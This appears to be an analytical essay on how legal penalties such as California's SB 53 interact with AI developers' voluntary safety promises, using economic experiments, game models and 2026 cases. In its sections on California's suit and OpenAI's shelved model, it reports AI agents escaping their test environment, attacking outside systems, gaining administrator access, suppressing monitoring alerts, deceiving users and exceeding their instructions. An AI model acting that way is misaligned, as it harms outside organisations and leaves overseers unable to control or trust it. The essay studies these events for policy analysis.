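If the hypothetical developer with a reputation worth $1.29 billion faces a 45% chance of detection, informal pressure amounts to about $582 million. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation adds at most $1 million. If the fine made customers and staff even 0.2% less likely to react to a breach, it would do more harm than good. If it made them 1% more likely to react, the gain would be almost six times the fine itself. For a leading developer, a law with such small penalties matters mostly through its effect on how others react to a breach.

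### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports how often parents collected their children late at ten centers over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centers almost doubled, and it stayed at the new level after they dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

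Gilson and colleagues explain the result as a change in how parents saw their obligation. Parents had treated being on time as a commitment to the community, but after the fine they treated lateness as extra child care they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that relies less on moral obligation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the center would do if they were often late, and may have feared something worse than a $3 charge. They learned from the fine that the penalty was mild.

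SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A manager who knows the cap could treat it as the price of breaking a promise, much as parents may have treated the fines for late daycare pickup in "A Fine Is a Price". But a developer that loses a case also gets an official finding against it, which customers and recruits can read, whereas few people would have heard about a parent's fine.

Laboratory experiments have found crowding out in dealings that look more like business. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) had one participant decide whether to enter a contract and another whether to perform it. They varied the chance that the law would catch a breach. Participants performed more reliably when enforcement was weak or strong than when it was in between. With weak enforcement, people are careful about whom they deal with, so a reputation for honesty brings in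 business. Moderate enforcement makes them comfortable dealing with almost anyone, which removes the reward for honesty, but it is too weak to stop cheating.

Similarly, if businesses assume that any AI developer covered by SB 53 must be reasonably safe, they may stop comparing developers on safety, even though the law does little to make the careless ones improve.

Fehr and Gächter (2001), in *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation?*, compared contracts that relied on trust with contracts that included a fine for shirking. With trust alone, many participants paid higher prices and worked harder than self-interest required. When a third party could impose a fine, average prices and effort both fell. The fines reduced the two sides' combined earnings, but buyers still preferred them because they kept a larger share of the smaller total. A legal sanction's popularity with those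 who use it is therefore weak evidence that it improves cooperation.

Later experiments complicate these results. *When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao, McCabe and Smith, 2008) found that threats often failed because of the incentives they created, not because of the intentions behind them. This challenges one explanation for crowding out, which is that a threat insults people by implying that they can't be trusted. If that is right, a fine could crowd out cooperation even when an impartial legislature sets it. *Trust and Reciprocity in Incentive Contracting* (Rigdon, 2009) found no evidence for the larger claim that trust alone motivates workers more efficiently than rewards or penalties do.

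Gilson and colleagues still judge that experiments provide much more evidence of crowding out than of complementarity. But they point out that if an experiment shows only that contracts damaged cooperation, researchers can't use it to predict when this will happen elsewhere.

### How a better contract can undermine a better promise

Crowding out can happen for purely economic reasons, even if people's feelings don't change. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, 1994) shows that a formal contract that works well gives both sides a better fallback, so each loses less by breaking an informal promise.

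Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer earns $100 a month from an informal bonus scheme and would earn nothing without it. It could save $300 once by refusing to pay the bonuses it owes. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the scheme's future earnings are worth $900 today, so the employer pays. Now suppose a court can check a new measure of output, and a formal contract based on it would earn the employer $80 a month. Cheating would then lose the employer only $20 a month, worth $180 today, which is less than the $300 it would save, so it would cheat. Workers can foresee this and won't trust the bonus scheme. The employer ends up with the formal contract and earns $80 a month, $20 less than it would have earned without the new measure.

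An audit requirement could weaken the informal pressure on an AI developer. In the running example, losing people's trust costs the developer $40 million a quarter. If customers knew that an official auditor checked every developer, they might keep buying from one they distrusted, and the loss might shrink to $25 million a quarter. At a 45% chance of detection, informal pressure would fall from $582 million to about $364 million, less than the $500 million the developer could gain by skipping a test. But an auditor would probably also notice the missing test. If audits raised the chance of detection to 70%, informal pressure would recover to about $566 million and the developer would run the test. Policymakers should therefore worry most about audits that reassure the public but detect few skipped tests.

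Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also showed that formal and informal contracts can complement each other. In some circumstances, neither is worthwhile alone, but a combination is. Formal pay tied to an objective measure can supply part of the incentive, so the informal bonus can be smaller and the employer is less tempted to withhold it.

### Evidence that law and trust reinforce each other

In *Order with Some Law*, Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004) reported laboratory evidence that formal contracts and informal enforcement complement each other. They found that cheap contracts help people cooperate when they are unlikely to deal with each other again. This fits the inequality, because such people are under little informal pressure for a contract to crowd out.

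Companies also seem to combine formal contracts with informal enforcement. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) studied businesses that bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers who wrote more customized contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation, and using both was associated with better results. In *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance*, Cao and Lumineau (2015) pooled 149 studies of relationships between organizations and found broadly the same pattern.

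This evidence comes from real companies, so it is more relevant to AI developers than evidence from games between students. But it is mostly correlational. A company that cares a lot about a project may both hire good lawyers and invest in the relationship, so its concern for the project could explain both the contract and the trust, even if neither helps the other.

*Crowding In*, a paper by the law professors Scott Baker and Albert Choi, describes one way in which law could strengthen reputational sanctions. According to its abstract, which Public Citizen published, legal and reputational sanctions both have drawbacks. Lawsuits are expensive, and people who act on reputation sometimes refuse to deal with a partner they should have kept. A lawsuit can reduce the second problem because it generates information about what a company did, which lets others punish it more accurately. Baker and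 Choi think this is especially useful when a promise is vague, such as "best efforts" or "good faith". They argue that the best system will often keep legal penalties low, to limit the cost of litigation, and let reputation supply the rest of the penalty.

In the version of the inequality that allows for mistaken punishment, suppose that without lawsuits p, the chance of punishment for a breach, is 40% and q, the quarterly chance of punishment by mistake, is 3%. The invented developer then expects to lose about $243 million by skipping its test, which is too little to deter it. If court records raised p to 60% and cut q to 1%, the expected loss would rise to about $577 million, enough to make the developer run the test even if the court never fined anyone.

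The study of British financial penalties provides some support. When officials announced misconduct, firms lost far more from the damage to their reputations than from the fines, but only if the victims were their own customers or investors. By analogy, an AI developer's business should suffer more if a court finds that it deceived its customers than if the court finds that it endangered strangers.

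Litigation also has to make the information public. Many lawsuits settle, and a company may pay more to settle if the terms keep its documents private. A case about "appropriate" safeguards could take years, and the developer may have retired the model by then.

### What heavy penalties do to candor

Gilson and colleagues accept that formal enforcement can crowd out informal enforcement, but they attribute this to heavy penalties for failures of substance. They argue that such penalties deprive people of the information they need to judge one another.

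Under American contract law, a court usually decides that exactly one party has breached. That party pays damages and can also lose benefits it had already earned under the contract. Suppose a drug company falls behind and asks its partner for three more months. If the partner is reasonable, the request helps them both, because the partner learns about the delay and can show good faith by agreeing, perhaps in return for a small concession. But the partner could instead treat the request as an admission that the company won't perform, declare the contract broken and claim damages. Gilson and colleagues compare this power to a "first strike" nuclear weapon. To avoid that risk, a cautious company says nothing and hopes to catch up.

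The partner then loses its warning about the schedule. Because heavy penalties make honest admissions and fair responses rarer, the two companies also have fewer chances to learn whether they can trust each other. Both sides start to focus on appearing to comply with the written terms, which makes their behavior harder to interpret.

A developer's safety staff face a similar problem when they find that their monitoring has missed something. Publishing the failure would help customers, rival developers and outside researchers, but it would also give a plaintiff evidence that the monitoring was inadequate. If the penalty is large enough, the company's lawyers will recommend publishing a shorter account or none. In the inequality, a larger L raises the second term but lowers p in the first, so a very severe law could give a developer less reason to keep promises that outsiders can check only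 through its own disclosures.

Under the low-powered enforcement that braiding relies on, a company gains by reporting a failure, because it can be liable only for hiding one.

### Whether companies behave like experimental subjects

Most participants in these experiments were individuals spending small sums, and none had a legal department. Gilson and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how a person's intrinsic motives relate to the behavior of institutions.

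Crowding out is probably weaker in a large company than it was in the day-care centers. The parents stopped feeling guilty, but a company's lawyers may never have thought of promises in terms of guilt. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Executives who already think this way feel little duty that a fine could replace.

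The engineers who run safety tests are individuals, however, and many of them feel a duty. *Responsibility and Effort in an Experimental Labor Market* (Charness, 2000) found that people behave less generously and honestly when an outside authority takes responsibility for an outcome. A safety researcher who used to ask whether a safeguard was good enough might start leaving that question to the lawyers who wrote the compliance framework. Customers and journalists could also scrutinize companies less if they assume that the Attorney General is watching. Nobody seems to have measured whether SB 53 has had either effect.

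The effect on candor, by contrast, is likely to be stronger in companies than in the laboratory. An AI developer has lawyers who review its public statements and know how a plaintiff would use an admission, whereas a parent who is late for day care apologizes without legal advice. Compared with individuals, large companies therefore seem less likely to lose their sense of obligation because of a fine and more likely to stop speaking openly.

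### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. The suit followed a formal investigation, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a wider effort to monitor the industry's compliance with state law. As of November 17, no court had ruled on any of the state's claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

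The California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents acting together. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was supposed to contain in a research environment. The state says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards when it trains and tests such models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

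The state calls the attack foreseeable and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It says OpenAI's agents have since turned out to be responsible for similar attacks, including one on a foreign government's health databases, and that some gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

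The state claims that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety, under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory's fumes. The nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI did, so it could succeed even if the company had never promised anything.

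Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the challenged practices. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, that could cost far more than the fines in SB 53.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, including by publishing technical and independent reports. The company says most of the incidents it has found were low-severity and had little or no impact. It has also promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office on industry-wide safety standards.

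### Why the state reached for older laws

The state cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute in the caption of its complaint, but it doesn't mention SB 53 there or in the opening paragraphs. SB 53 could still play a role, because a business practice can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. But the state has built its case mainly on laws much older than frontier AI.

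One reason is probably that SB 53 is poorly suited to the attack. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the stricter original bill, instead of vetoing it.

The state might have used SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban exempts statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Under the older Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, whatever the company intended. Penalties under that law can also be higher. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, but courts may count each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about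 $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Developers who expected to pay at most $1 million, the cap on fines in SB 53, for a false assurance may have been mistaken. If the state wins, that cap will look less like the price of giving a false assurance.

### When "appropriate safeguards" becomes a misleading statement

Some of the safety assurances that California calls misleading are heavily hedged. According to the state's Department of Justice, OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it used "appropriate safeguards" throughout product development. The department says OpenAI also described robust monitoring, research environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out, and experimental tests run under strict control and constant oversight.

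To show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework to adopt appropriate safeguards, the state would need to establish which safeguards were appropriate, but it can show that OpenAI misled people by comparing what the company said with what its staff knew at the time. The state alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were insufficient. If that is true, OpenAI's private documents could give the word "appropriate" a fairly definite meaning, since a company can hardly claim that a safeguard was appropriate when its own rules required a better one.

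OpenAI may answer that the word is too vague to deceive anyone. American courts often dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning general praise that no reasonable customer would rely on. A judge could well put "appropriate safeguards" in that category. "Constant oversight" is harder to dismiss, because a witness can say whether anyone was watching. Definite assurances therefore carry more legal risk in this suit than hedged ones, which gives developers another reason to prefer vague wording.

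The nuisance claim raises the opposite problem. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes Bonta summarizing the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". "Proper" is no more precise than "appropriate", so a judge would have to decide what a careful developer would have done. That would be high-powered enforcement, and it would give outsiders their first authoritative ruling on whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

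### Whether developers will say less

The suit has already had one of the effects Baker and Choi predict. The public learned from it that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and customers, recruits and reporters can act on that figure before there is a verdict. They should treat it with some care, since the state chose it to support its case, and OpenAI says that most incidents did little or no harm.

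But OpenAI gave the figure to the Attorney General's office, which then used it in a lawsuit. Boone reports that Bonta also relied on two of the company's publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Research on how models escape supervision is some of the most useful safety work a company can publish, but any lawyer at a rival developer would notice that a plaintiff can quote it as proof that the company knew of the danger.

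Developers may not become much more secretive. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems, and California has not sued them, so disclosure alone evidently doesn't provoke a lawsuit. Hiding incidents is also risky, because a judge may be less sympathetic to a company that did so. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI could not have kept the July attack secret for long, because Hugging Face had discovered it. SB 53 also sets a minimum for disclosure by requiring large developers to publish a framework and their risk summaries.

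Legal penalties are most likely to change what a developer discloses voluntarily. It may remove confident descriptions of its testing from its website, which would matter little if they were untrue. It would matter more if the developer stopped disclosing near misses that no outsider noticed and no law requires anyone to report. Staff might also stop writing down their doubts about a safeguard, leaving less evidence for the next investigator, verifier or whistleblower.

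OpenAI's proposal for strengthening SB 53 would cover only some of these incidents. The Next Web reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal might not cover an agent that escaped its test environment but attacked nobody, or one that disabled its developer's own monitoring.

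Other fields protect people who report or fix their mistakes. A US pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a program run by NASA, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. The program gets reports that regulators would otherwise never see. American courts also generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies won't hesitate to make repairs. California could adopt a similar rule for AI that reduces or waives the penalty when a developer promptly reports a loss of control, but heavily penalizes concealing one. The rule would need an exception for serious harm, so that developers couldn't escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it.

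The court could apply the same idea here by ordering OpenAI to report every loss of control to the state and to let an independent expert inspect its test environments. This would give outsiders better information for years. If the court instead based a large penalty on the number of incidents OpenAI had admitted, other developers would have good reason not to count theirs.

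## Competition, revised promises and high stakes

Fines, lost customers and angry staff deter a developer only if it would lose more from them than it would gain by breaking its promise. Competition can make that gain very large. It can also make a developer care less about its reputation a few years from now.

The self-enforcement condition, G ≤ p × δ/(1−δ) × (V − F), can fail if the discount factor δ falls or the gain G rises. The invented developer would lose $40 million a quarter if people stopped trusting it, so its reputation is worth about $1.29 billion when δ is 0.97. If δ were 0.9, δ/(1−δ) would fall from 32.3 to 9, and the reputation would be worth only $360 million. The developer would then skip a safety test to gain $500 million, even if it were certain to be caught. It would also skip the test if δ stayed at 0.97 but the gain rose to $5 billion, nearly four times what its reputation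 is worth.

### When future trust is worth less

The discount factor δ reflects both a company's financing costs and the chance that the future business never comes. Suppose ordinary financing costs alone give a quarterly δ of 0.97, and the developer sees a 7% chance each quarter that the AI race will end and its reputation will stop mattering. Its δ is then 0.97 × 0.93, or about 0.9, which is equivalent to an interest rate of about 52% a year. A company with ordinary financing costs will therefore discount the future this heavily if it expects the race to last only three or four more years.

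A known end date weakens trust even more. In the last period, a company has no future business to protect, so it breaks its promise if it gains anything by doing so. Its customers can foresee this and have no reason to trust it then. The company therefore has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning can undo trust in every earlier period. Economists call this the last-period problem. Nobody knows when or whether the AI race will end, so trust need not unravel completely, but expecting it to end still weakens trust.

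A developer that expects a decisive lead may think customers will have to buy from it whether they trust it or not, which raises F toward V. One that expects rivals to overtake it may think it will lose its customers however honest it is, which lowers V toward F. Either belief gives the developer less reason to protect its reputation. But a three-month delay does the leader little harm when no rival is close behind, which gives it one reason to be more careful than the others.

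High stakes can also make trust more valuable. If the $40 million quarterly loss grew by 2% every quarter along with the market, the developer's reputation would be worth about $3.7 billion. If the gain and the quarterly loss both became ten times larger, the developer's decision wouldn't change. A promise is in danger when the immediate gain from breaking it grows faster than the value of being trusted.

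Competition for staff may help too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Even if candidates are sincere, the approach probably works better for practices that rivals can copy cheaply than for long delays.

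### A model of promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether voluntary promises can survive a race. In the model, two developers compete for a large prize that takes about 100 steps of work to reach. At each step, a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them, which is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned.

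Under the model's main settings, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Suppose the careless developer's risk of disaster is 60%. Two careful developers each earn about 51 units per step. If one turns careless, it expects about 61, and its careful rival gets about 1. If both are careless, each expects about 31. Each developer is tempted to cut corners, but both would be better off if neither did.

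This conflict arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers are careful out of self-interest. Below it, racing is better even for the two developers jointly.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and anyone who breaks it is slowed down as a punishment, either by the other developer (at some cost to its own speed) or by an outside institution. A developer can follow one of five strategies:

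- promise, and keep the promise if the rival also makes it, but never punish;
- promise, keep the promise on the same condition, and punish a rival that cheats;
- promise and cheat;
- refuse to promise and ignore safety;
- refuse to promise but be careful anyway.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most, and calculated how often each strategy prevailed. When the risk was low, most developers refused to promise and raced. In the lower part of the conflict range, most promised, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, most were careful without a promise.

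Voluntary promises also did better than a rule that punished all careless conduct. That rule discouraged risk-taking even where it would have benefited everyone in the model, and when punishment was inefficient, it left more carelessness in the conflict range. But promises worked only when breaking them was punished, and inefficient punishment allowed some developers to prosper by making promises and breaking them.

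The model gives reason for optimism about last periods. Its prize is far larger than anything developers earn along the way, and reputation has no value after the race, yet the sanction still deters cheating because it slows a cheat down before the finish. By analogy, a court order or the loss of key engineers during a race should deter a developer more than a bad reputation afterward.

However, everyone in the model knows what "careful" means and can see whether a rival is being careful, so the promises in the model are not hedged. A disaster also harms only the developer that causes it. When Han and colleagues find that risk-taking is collectively better, they therefore leave out harm to others, such as the victims of an epidemic. Developers also keep one strategy for the whole race, so none can make a promise, benefit from it and then rewrite it.

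### How Anthropic replaced its central pledge

Anthropic rewrote its most important promise in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The pledge was hedged, because Anthropic decided what was acceptable, but it clearly committed the company to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

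Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If a model could automate the work of top research teams, for example, the company recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even spies backed by a leading state couldn't steal or misuse it. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, assess the model's alignment and publish what it finds.

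The new policy contains firmer promises about information. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances and may criticize them publicly. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". This resembles the advice one could draw from braiding theory, which is to be exact about information and flexible about safeguards. But nobody who reads the reports can stop Anthropic from releasing a model, whereas Pharmacopeia's partner could stop paying for research.

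In its announcement, Anthropic said the old policy had worked in some ways. The need to comply had pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It gave three reasons for the change:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
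- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had shifted toward competitiveness.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND has described a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore kept its promise while doing so required fairly little sacrifice and changed it before the sacrifice became large, roughly as the inequality predicts.

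Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described pressure to declare models less capable than they were, and GovAI notes that this could mislead the public about the risk. A promise to stop at a threshold is not much use if it makes the company reluctant to admit reaching it. On trust, Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) mainly argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast".

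Some of that impression seems to have come from Anthropic's own staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. If the commenter is right, the caveat in the text did not match how employees and outsiders understood the promise.

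The timing is also a reason for suspicion. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". However, the old policy's response to that threshold included a written case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic published such a report anyway.

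### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to catch up.

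These promises are weaker than the old one but may be easier to believe. A leader loses little by waiting, and a developer whose rivals are all careful is less likely to lose ground to a reckless one. G is fairly small in both situations, so the promise is more likely to be self-enforcing. The promises don't cover a close race against careless rivals, where a developer would lose the most by delaying and a mistake is perhaps most likely. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the conditional promises don't cover. It added this in April, after readers had asked for clearer language.

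Earlier safety policies also had clauses about rivals. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google's February 2025 framework was looser, in that Google described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

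OpenAI's and Google's clauses, like Anthropic's older one, let a developer do less when a rival is careless. Anthropic's current promises instead require it to do more when rivals are careful or far behind. Under OpenAI's conditions, quietly doing less would at least be a clear breach. But each developer judges its rivals' behavior while seeing little of their work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, which is again the problem of noise. If each developer mistakes the others' secrecy for carelessness, all of them could lower their safeguards without breaking a promise.

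In Han and colleagues' model, the most successful developers in the conflict range also made their own care depend on their rivals' care. They could do this safely because they could see who had promised and who had cheated. Conditional clauses between real developers would work better if an independent party, such as California's proposed verifiers, told each company what the others were doing.

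### What the revision cost Anthropic

No study has isolated how much the revision hurt Anthropic, but the obvious signs suggest that it did little harm. The company's revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, and it got the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Neither fact shows how Anthropic would have done if it had kept the pledge.

Critics were angry. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calling the policy empty and claiming never to have believed in it, but people who never trusted a company can't punish it by withdrawing their trust. By November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of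 its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. Their anger therefore isn't good evidence of how much the February revision hurt Anthropic.

Although Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop, Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

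Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence against the claim that investors won't tolerate restraint, because nobody has adjusted the figure for the wider market, rumors about a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, and six weeks is a short delay. Reporters also described the decision differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) called it a pause in general releases. Outsiders can see whether a company releases a model, but they have to take its word about when training begins.

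The announcement also shows that Anthropic will do much less alone than it wants the industry to do. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Amodei hopes to formalize the company's new steps over time, but two days after the announcement Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

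### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

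The decision probably cost OpenAI some sales. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell, and it launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November. The lost sales may therefore have been fairly modest.

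There are at least four plausible reasons for the decision, and they aren't exclusive:

- **Outside pressure.** OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and critics and its own staff were watching closely.
- **Legal risk.** California was investigating the company, and a deceptive model that exceeded its instructions could have given the state another example.
- **Conviction.** Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The company had also said in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that stronger safeguards were guiding the pace of its work.
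- **Product quality.** Few businesses want an agent that deceives them or does things they didn't ask for.

Each of these would have led OpenAI to make the same announcement. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI set its standard, how earlier models had scored against it, and what managers said about the investigation and the launch schedule. If OpenAI had released an earlier model with similar scores before the Hugging Face attack, pressure would seem a better explanation than conviction. Employees may know these details, but the public doesn't. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic, writing that its hand is sometimes forced "in ways that are not obvious".

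The reason for OpenAI's restraint matters for predicting what it will do next time. The restraint may fade within months if it depends on press attention, or last until the case ends if it depends on a lawsuit. Restraint based on conviction could last longer, but only while the people who hold that conviction stay in charge. If OpenAI was mainly avoiding a bad product, its decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a model that served its customers well but could help someone build a biological weapon.

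Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The episode shows that a developer sometimes acts on a hedged standard to its own disadvantage, which is a reason to doubt that such standards are always empty, even though nobody outside the company can say why OpenAI acted on this one.

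### Honest adaptation or an empty promise

Relational contracts are supposed to change. Macaulay's salespeople let customers cancel orders, and Pharmacopeia's steering committee could rewrite the research plan. A company that can't revise a bad promise has a reason to hide its failures or to promise nothing. On this view, Anthropic behaved well. It rewrote the policy openly when it could have cheated, explained the change and kept the old versions online. It said it had considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

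Anthropic has also continued to report on its goals. In February, it set a goal of finding more ways around its filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Its later policy changes have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to approve outside reviewers. In July, it stopped sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of some information.

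The objection is that business partners have a say in revisions, while recruits who joined Anthropic because of the old pledge, and officials who relied on it, could not refuse the new one. Customers who canceled an order still paid the seller's major expenses, and Pharmacopeia's committee had to agree unanimously. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another company official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. *The Voluntary Brake*, an unsigned newsletter essay, argues that a limit the company controls becomes negotiable "precisely when it is most needed". Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic.

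The inequality helps to show how much force a promise loses when it can be revised. Suppose people react to an open revision only a fifth as strongly as they would to a discovered breach. Because the revision is public, the invented developer is certain to bear its cost of about $259 million. Breaking the promise secretly, with a 45% chance of detection, has an expected cost of about $582 million. The developer would gain $500 million by skipping its test, so it would not break the promise secretly, but it would revise the promise and then skip the test.

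Critics could punish revisions more harshly, but this helps only up to a point. If they reacted 60% as strongly to a revision as to a breach, revising would cost about $776 million, more than the expected cost of cheating. A developer that could gain $600 million by skipping the test would then skip it secretly. Critics who want honesty therefore have to keep the cost of revising openly below the expected cost of cheating, which leaves developers a cheaper way out of any promise that becomes expensive.

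Requiring advance notice would make that way out harder to abuse, and it wouldn't encourage secrecy. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. If the company had to publish changes 90 days ahead, employees, customers and officials could object while the old promise still applied, and the company couldn't drop a safeguard in the week a model turned out to need it.
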